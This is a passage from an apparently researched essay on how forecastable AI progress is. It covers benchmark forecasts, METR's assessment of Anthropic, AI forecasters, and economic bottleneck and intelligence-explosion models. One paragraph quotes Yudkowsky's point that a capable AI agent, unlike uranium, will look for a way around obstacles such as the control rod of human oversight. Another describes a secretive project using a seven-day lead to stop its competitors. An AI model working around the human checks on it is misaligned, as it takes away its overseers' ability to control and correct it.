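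In the same survey, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional in the top tenth of nearly every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The panelists were also predicting what most of the panel would agree on, so their answers partly reflect how strict they expect their colleagues to be.

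Short-range forecasts on other questions were also too low. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the total was already $100 billion by July.

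### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. These errors are small compared with most others from the period, and Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

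Metaculus asks forecasters when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. By 2023, their median date had moved from the early 2040s to about 2026. It has since drifted later, even though AI kept beating forecasts on individual tests. In late July 2026, the median of about 1,800 forecasters was 23 August 2028. One likely reason for the drift is that a single system must pass several particular tests, including a conversation test and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Companies have little reason to build a system for that combination, so the date depends on what they choose to attempt as well as on what AI can do.

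A forecaster can move a predicted date later without having made a mistake. If an event has an even chance of happening in each two-year period and doesn't happen in the first, a sensible forecaster will move her median two years later. The Metaculus crowd's error can be measured only once the event occurs.

### A steady total

Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 150 in August 2025, by OpenAI's GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, by GPT-6 Astra. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimates of 14 or 15 for the trend. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score would have given a forecast of 166 for September 2026, which is one point too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 17 points too low.

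Over thirteen months in which forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics, a simple rule predicted the overall index almost exactly. The index combines gains that arrive at different times in different fields, so it moves more smoothly than its parts. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models have done better on software tests than their overall index would suggest, and worse on mathematics.

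The index changed pace once. Epoch estimates that it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the earlier rate was about 8 points a year. In early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last, and Todd says many of his forecasts were halfway between the two rates. After a year, such a forecast would be about 3.5 points too low, or roughly three months behind. Scores on a single test can change a lot in three months, as in the example of odds that double every six weeks, where the score would rise from 46% to 77%.

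This is good evidence that people could predict the general level of AI ability a year ahead while missing its effects in particular fields. But the index has no natural unit. Even someone who predicts its value perfectly has to guess which tasks the next 15 points will make possible, and nobody knows what society will look like when the index reaches 200.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

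To estimate a time horizon, METR times people on many tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This method works while the model fails many of the tasks. Once the model completes most of the longest ones, the curve crosses 50% beyond the task lengths that METR has measured well.

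METR's May 2026 page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 50% horizon of Mythos was "at least" 16 hours. If only five tasks were longer than that, one extra success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, and the estimated horizon might increase by many hours. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because METR would have to find skilled people and time them for days.

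The ceiling affects everyone who relies on the measure, however clever or well informed. If one forecaster expects a 50% horizon of 30 hours next year and another expects 100 hours, no result from these tasks could show which was closer. The 80% horizon reaches the ceiling later than the 50% horizon, so the panel's question about 8 hours at 80% may still get a clear answer.

The entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) that tests favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. He cites internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, which show much shorter horizons than METR's. He says OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If so, an observer can forecast METR's measure well and still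 badly overestimate how much work AI will do unaided.

### What insiders know

In a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 post, a forecaster who took part in both the MATH contest and the 2022 tournament wrote that he had declined to answer the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another reader replied that forecasting contests should welcome such knowledge, and a third that using it would break a promise of confidentiality. If insiders usually abstain, public forecasts will leave out some of the best evidence.

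In 2026 METR had a rare chance to compare the two points of view. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and researchers, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, though the data were compatible with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

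Outsiders had not seen the most recent part of this evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that it came from unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument is much harder to make once the internal models are included.

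The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers gives 1.4. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work, but argued that publishing the evidence could help competitors go faster. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement.

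Some forecasters changed their minds a great deal. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an AI system that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported. Both had studied the subject for years, so their surprise probably reflects missing information more than poor reasoning. Their surprise doesn't prove that the new dates are right.

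The advantage of seeing a model early lasts only until the company releases it. If a model is released in December, someone who tested it in July has known for five months what it can do. That is very useful for forecasting December but much less useful for forecasting 2030, since insiders haven't seen the models of 2029 either. If progress gets faster, though, a five-month lead covers a larger difference in ability.

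Insiders also make mistakes that outsiders catch. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic. Todd finds that they were mostly the only group that predicted faster progress than occurred, but that someone who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

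### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. In a discussion with the economist Tyler Cowen, the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen's estimate looks closer so far.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters on events that haven't happened yet. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank slightly above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets,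 where people bet on events. In April, superforecasters had still led on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with come from a single survey in 2024. The institute extrapolates from that survey and acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new survey of superforecasters for autumn 2026. "Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy.

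ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price for each market question, so a system can do quite well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had reliably beaten it, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Neither the best machines nor the best people have therefore clearly shown forecasting skill of their own on these questions.

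On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours and beat four start-ups with more than $15 million in funding between them. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only about four months. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

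Speed gives AI systems much of their advantage. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen writes that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. AI systems can do full analyses where people often have to guess because the work would take them too long.

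Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year before the post, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts interviewed for the post thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Predicting what a law or a pause in AI development would achieve requires answering questions of this kind.

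Reasoning ability and effort can help forecasters see much further ahead. The *Hindustan Times* article cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. It is unclear how much further anyone could see. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sports and 6% less for film revenues, which might mean that little was left to predict. The post replies that sport is a poor guide to how predictable other events are, because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. If AI forecasters become much better than people, some events that now seem unknowable will turn out to have been foreseeable.

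### Whether foresight is getting shorter

If the prediction horizon were shrinking, errors would grow for forecasts made with the same lead time. For example, if one-year forecasts of AI were off by 10% in 2023, 20% in 2025 and 40% in 2027, people would be getting worse at predicting it. A large error in a long-range forecast doesn't show that the horizon is shrinking, as Hanson argued about old predictions.

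The available records don't show a clear trend of this sort. Forecasters missed the 2022 MATH result by 38 percentage points, but the next year, with about the same lead time, the result fell near the middle of Steinhardt's range. Extrapolating a constant rate of growth about one year ahead predicted the Epoch index well in 2026. Todd says his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once he trusted the faster trend and stopped thinking in percentage points.

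Most of the errors in forecasts of AI test results were also in the same direction. A forecaster whose estimates are always too low can correct them by aiming higher. That wouldn't help at a real barrier to prediction, where the errors would be larger, with some forecasts far too high and others far too low.

But the records are too patchy to rule out a shrinking horizon either. Forecasters keep switching tests as AI masters the old ones, and a 20-point error means something different on each test. The people answering also change, and they learn from earlier misses. A better study would ask the same people the same kind of question every year, always about one year ahead, using a measure with no maximum score, and compare their answers with a simple trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey, could supply some of this data.

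METR's findings at Anthropic suggest how the forecasting horizon might shrink even if forecasters don't get worse. If the pace of progress has doubled, a one-year forecast now has to cover as much change as a two-year forecast used to. Like the observer who keeps up with hyperbolic growth, a forecaster could then foresee the same amount of progress as before, but it would span half as many years.

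## Whether a breakdown in one field spreads to the rest

METR's estimate of faster progress concerns AI models at one company, so a farmer, a judge or a bond trader can't tell from it whether their own forecasts will get worse. Rapid growth and unpredictability could each spread from AI to other fields without the other, because an enormous change can be easy to foresee and a small one can be a complete surprise.

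### Local and global change

Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, which is confined to one group, from a global one. The table applies this distinction to fields and also shows whether forecasters kept their skill.

| | Prediction holds | Prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one field | From August 2025 to September 2026, the Epoch index of AI ability rose about as fast as its trend implied | After 2016, Go experts could no longer tell which moves a strong player would consider |
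| Change across the economy | Assuming steady growth predicted world output fairly well in the later twentieth century | A farmer in 1700 could not foresee industrial growth |

Sandberg uses "local" to describe who takes off, whereas the table's rows show which fields are affected. Strong Go programs changed one field in many countries at once. A single company with superhuman machines might advance in many fields before its competitors advanced in any.

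In his comment for the 1998 debate, Sandberg doubted that a small group could get far ahead of everybody else in every area, because it would need specialists in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely is somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. That guess depends on specialists being people, who take decades to train. If a company could copy a trained machine as easily as a file, the group could be much smaller.

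If a break can be local, there can also be several of them. Magee and Devezas allowed for this in the title of a 2011 paper, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?*

### Reasons to expect containment

The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford, another of the 1998 commentators, thought that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity. He wrote that any singularity "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there is always such a term. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would keep interrupting a group that tried to leave everyone else behind. The group would also still have to protect its necessities from people who envied it.

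The ceiling *K* in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth is a resistive term of this kind. That example showed that any friction can keep growth finite, but only strong friction prevents an abrupt change.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a current example of such friction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. Benford's other prediction, that most people would barely notice the group that had gone ahead, is harder to accept, because people who envy a group and do business with it have noticed it.

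Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman machines would take over everything people care about. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that both humans and bacteria have good claims to be the dominant species on earth. Machines might fill a niche that people hardly occupy and have little reason to compete for the rest. Life would then be as predictable as before in the areas left to people.

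This is possible, but separate niches often depend on the same resources. A data centre and a household may buy electricity from the same grid, so the household's bills could become harder to forecast even if no machine's actions were aimed at it. Bacteria are not an entirely reassuring example either, since people make antibiotics to kill them even though people and bacteria don't compete for the same work.

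The philosopher Max More argued that even a sudden leap in intelligence would have gradual effects. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is strongest for one machine among billions of people and weaker for millions of such machines, which could cooperate with one another. He accepted that the number matters.

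In a list post, Hal Finney suggested that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. This could cause "social shear", with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back, and still others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this. He said people had always had far more ideas than they could carry out, and had long been limited by how fast they could absorb change.

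If Hanson is right, many forecasts of daily life will remain reliable because society absorbs new technology slowly. People can predict what most households will use in five years from what a few use today, no matter how many inventions are still in laboratories. Forecasts are most at risk where adoption could be either fast or slow, as when a shopkeeper doesn't know whether her competitors will adopt a new system next year or in ten years.

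### Slow steps

Economists have a more exact version of the argument for containment. Suppose a job has two steps that take an hour each. If a machine makes the first step ten times faster, the job takes 66 minutes instead of 120, so output rises 1.8 times. If the first step takes no time at all, the job still takes an hour, and output only doubles. The formula is the harmonic mean of the two speeds *a* and *b*, each measured relative to its starting value:

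output = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

The slow step becomes more of a bottleneck as the other step improves. It takes up half the total time at first and 91% once the other step is ten times faster.

The result depends on the job needing both steps. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is one half for the harmonic mean, one for the geometric mean, and infinite for an ordinary average. The table shows how output changes under each rule when one of two equally weighted inputs changes and the other doesn't.

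| Rule for combining the inputs | One input ten times better | One input improves without limit | One input ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | No limit | 0.32 |
| Ordinary average | 5.5 | No limit | 0.55 |

Much of the economic dispute about AI is over which row describes the world. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion, Jones and Jones found in 2017 that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and cause a growth singularity, but that hard-to-improve sectors would keep growth bounded. In a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but slowly improving human labour still holds growth back because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

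*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says their result shows that automation can drive explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in the chain of production. The paper argues that the last weak link will be checking the machines' work. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight "bottlenecks the singularity".

That 1% prevents infinite output but still allows a very large increase. If a share *s* of working time becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the time doubles output, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. An increase that large within a few years would surprise nearly everybody.

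The share of time left unautomated can also shrink. If automation halves it every year, the ceiling doubles every year. An April 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek allows for this. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, growth in the model can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. So how quickly people and machines can remove the next bottleneck matters more than whether one exists today.

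AI research also has bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If the system's total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, the arithmetic is the same as for the two-step job. Progress speeds up while the improvable algorithm uses much of the compute, then stalls once the other uses most of it, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

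An observer in the middle of a spurt would have trouble telling it from the start of something much larger. She could judge better by finding out which parts of the work are speeding up and what share of the total cost they make up.

### Intelligence as an input to everything

One argument that a breakdown would spread is that intelligence, unlike most other inputs, can be applied to whatever step is slowest. A better Go program improves only Go, but if chip factories hold up progress, a machine that reasons well can work on designing them.

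In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to explain what self-sustaining growth requires. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the reactor from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, through the fissions it caused, to an average of *k* further neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. In the experiment, *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

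The number of neutrons took two minutes to double because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% that appeared with a delay. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delayed neutrons therefore made the reaction about 1,200 times slower, but only because the prompt neutrons could not sustain it alone.

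The pile makes clear that the argument about human oversight assumes the machines cannot sustain progress without human work. If they can, a small amount of slow human work does not set the pace of AI research. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the pile as evidence about AI, and he notes that uranium does not try to push out the control rod, whereas a capable agent will usually look for a way around an obstacle. This difference is a serious objection to Benford, whose resistive term stays in place while everything else changes.

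Whether a takeoff stays in one place depends largely on how easily improvements can spread. Yudkowsky compares economic growth with human evolution. Technical knowledge crosses borders, so China, partly by importing knowledge from elsewhere, could grow at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%. Genetic improvements in early humans did not spread to chimpanzees, so chimpanzees kept falling further behind.

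In his extreme local scenario, a few secretive projects build systems too different to exchange improvements. One project makes a basic discovery and grows so quickly that a lead of only seven days is enough for it to stop its competitors. In the extreme global scenario, many similar AI systems trade improvements and none gets far ahead. He leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because he expected very large returns from using intelligence to increase intelligence. If a discovery brought complete superiority in five seconds, the next project would be unlikely to make it within that time.

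Even his global scenario might leave people out, because an AI system can install another system's improvement and a human brain can't. Growth that is global among machines could then be local from a human point of view, as human growth was for chimpanzees.

### Three kinds of explosion

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate the feedback into three loops. AI can improve its own software, design better chips, and, with robots, build more chips. They expect AI to automate these in that order, giving a new type of intelligence explosion as each loop is added to the earlier ones.

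| Type | What AI has to improve | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip designs | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip designs and the number of chips | Years to build a new chip factory | About 90% |

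These chances apply once AI has taken over the relevant work, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. The figure for software rests partly on an estimate that doubling the cognitive work put into software yields 1.2 doublings of its output. Progress accelerates if the yield is above one doubling, but the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is compatible with progress slowing down as well as with explosive growth.

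A software explosion, the fastest type, is also the most local, since it could take place inside a few data centres. Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, transport, construction and factories, so it could not happen without changing much of the economy.

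Outside observers might miss a software explosion until its results appeared, because all the work would be private. They would almost certainly notice thousands of robots building chip factories, and each factory would take years at first. This industrial growth, the kind most likely to spread to ordinary life, would therefore give them more warning, unless a software explosion came first and sped up construction.

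### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Good thought that machines able to design better machines would certainly cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their simplest model, it would if the exponent φ in the growth equation is above 1, as in hyperbolic growth.

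They estimate the condition from three relationships:

1. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given ability requires) adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index.
2. In the past, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To keep progress from slowing, each doubling of efficiency must therefore produce a doubling of research effort.
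3. The extra 4.5 points must supply that doubling, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the loop fades out unless people keep adding researchers and computers.

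Small changes in the assumptions can close the gap between 9% and 15%. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured across all parts of AI development, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop is already strong enough.

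Other corrections make a self-sustaining loop look less likely. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and if the true gain was twofold, the return is only about 4% per point. Research effort has also probably grown more than threefold lately. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If effort has grown faster than assumed, each bit of progress now takes more of it, and the threshold is higher. The calculation helps show what to measure, but it can't settle whether the loop sustains itself.

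The speed of progress doesn't show whether AI research has become self-amplifying either. In the model described in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in pace, but that finding alone is consistent with either a strengthening feedback loop or much higher spending on computers.

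Even a self-sustaining loop might remain narrow. AI research needs the abilities that improve algorithms, and many of these are easy to train because a computer can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think such abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. They imagine old mathematical puzzles being solved and computational chemistry producing new materials while messier fields progress slowly.

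### From faster work to more output

The evidence so far is consistent with a large change in one field having smaller effects on the wider economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

These numbers roughly fit a job with one fast step and several slow ones. If coding had taken up about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only about 56%. That limit could be too low, because 180% was the largest effect found and firms may still be reorganising the other steps.

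The measures that Cunningham and colleagues collect show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The three measures cover different people, so they don't show how a single gain spreads through the economy, but none suggests that growth has spread far beyond software.

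The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for such a spread in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (first released in 2015). If information technology can replace other inputs, its share of the economy should rise as it gets cheaper, and productivity should grow faster and faster. If it cannot, its share should shrink, like the share of time taken by the fast step in the two-step job. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

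His data predate the AI systems of the 2020s, and the survey of executives only partly updates the data, because it covers only what managers have noticed. Tests of this kind are also slow, because they detect a change only once it has reached national statistics. A software explosion confined to a few companies could be well under way before any test came out positive.

### Surprise without growth

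Bottlenecks limit how much uncertainty about one step affects forecasts of the whole job, just as they limit how much speeding up that step raises output. Suppose an observer cannot tell whether the first step of the two-step job will become ten times or a thousand times faster. Her forecasts for that step differ by a factor of 100, but her forecasts for the whole job differ by only about 10%, because output rises to 1.8 times its original level in one case and 2.0 times in the other. Someone who knows almost nothing about AI can therefore still forecast an industry's output quite well, as long as the industry's slow steps stay slow.

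When a job needs every step, the other steps limit how much an improvement in one step can raise output, but they don't limit the damage from a slowdown. If a job has two one-hour steps and the first becomes ten times slower, the job takes 11 hours instead of two, and output falls to 0.18 of its old level. If a step fails completely, the whole job can stop.

A large part of the economy depends on encryption. RSA, a widely used cipher, is secure only as long as nobody can quickly factor very large numbers, and no one has proved that this must remain hard. If a mathematician or an AI system discovered a fast method, the advance would be confined to number theory and would not make factories more productive. But anyone who had the method could read messages and forge digital signatures that relied on RSA. Banks, hospitals and software companies that still used RSA could no longer be sure who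 had sent them an instruction.

Many forecasts outside mathematics would then fail at once, including routine ones, such as how many online payments a bank would process the following week. Whoever found the method could foresee the disruption, but if they kept the method secret, everyone else would go on confidently making forecasts that would soon fail.

Surprise can also spread through politics. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the Trump administration, which had earlier taken a hands-off approach to AI, responded to Anthropic's model Mythos with new policy. A company that assumed light regulation when forecasting its business could have been wrong because of that one model, even if it never used AI and the economy grew no faster. Laws and elections can change much faster than factories can, so slow physical steps offer less protection against this kind of surprise.

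How far a failure spreads depends on whether people have a substitute for what failed. In the table of combining rules, an input that becomes ten times worse cuts output to 0.18 of its original level when nothing can replace it, but only to 0.55 when the other input is a full substitute. A tenfold improvement in one input raises output 5.5 times with a full substitute, compared with 1.8 times without one. An economy in which AI could easily replace slow human work would therefore be more prone to explosive growth and less vulnerable to the failure of any single part.

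Cryptographers have developed substitutes for RSA that don't depend on factoring, and organisations have begun to adopt them. An organisation that had already switched would be much less exposed to the discovery, although anyone who had recorded its older messages could now read them. The discovery might close a bank's website for a week while a market stall that takes only cash traded as usual.
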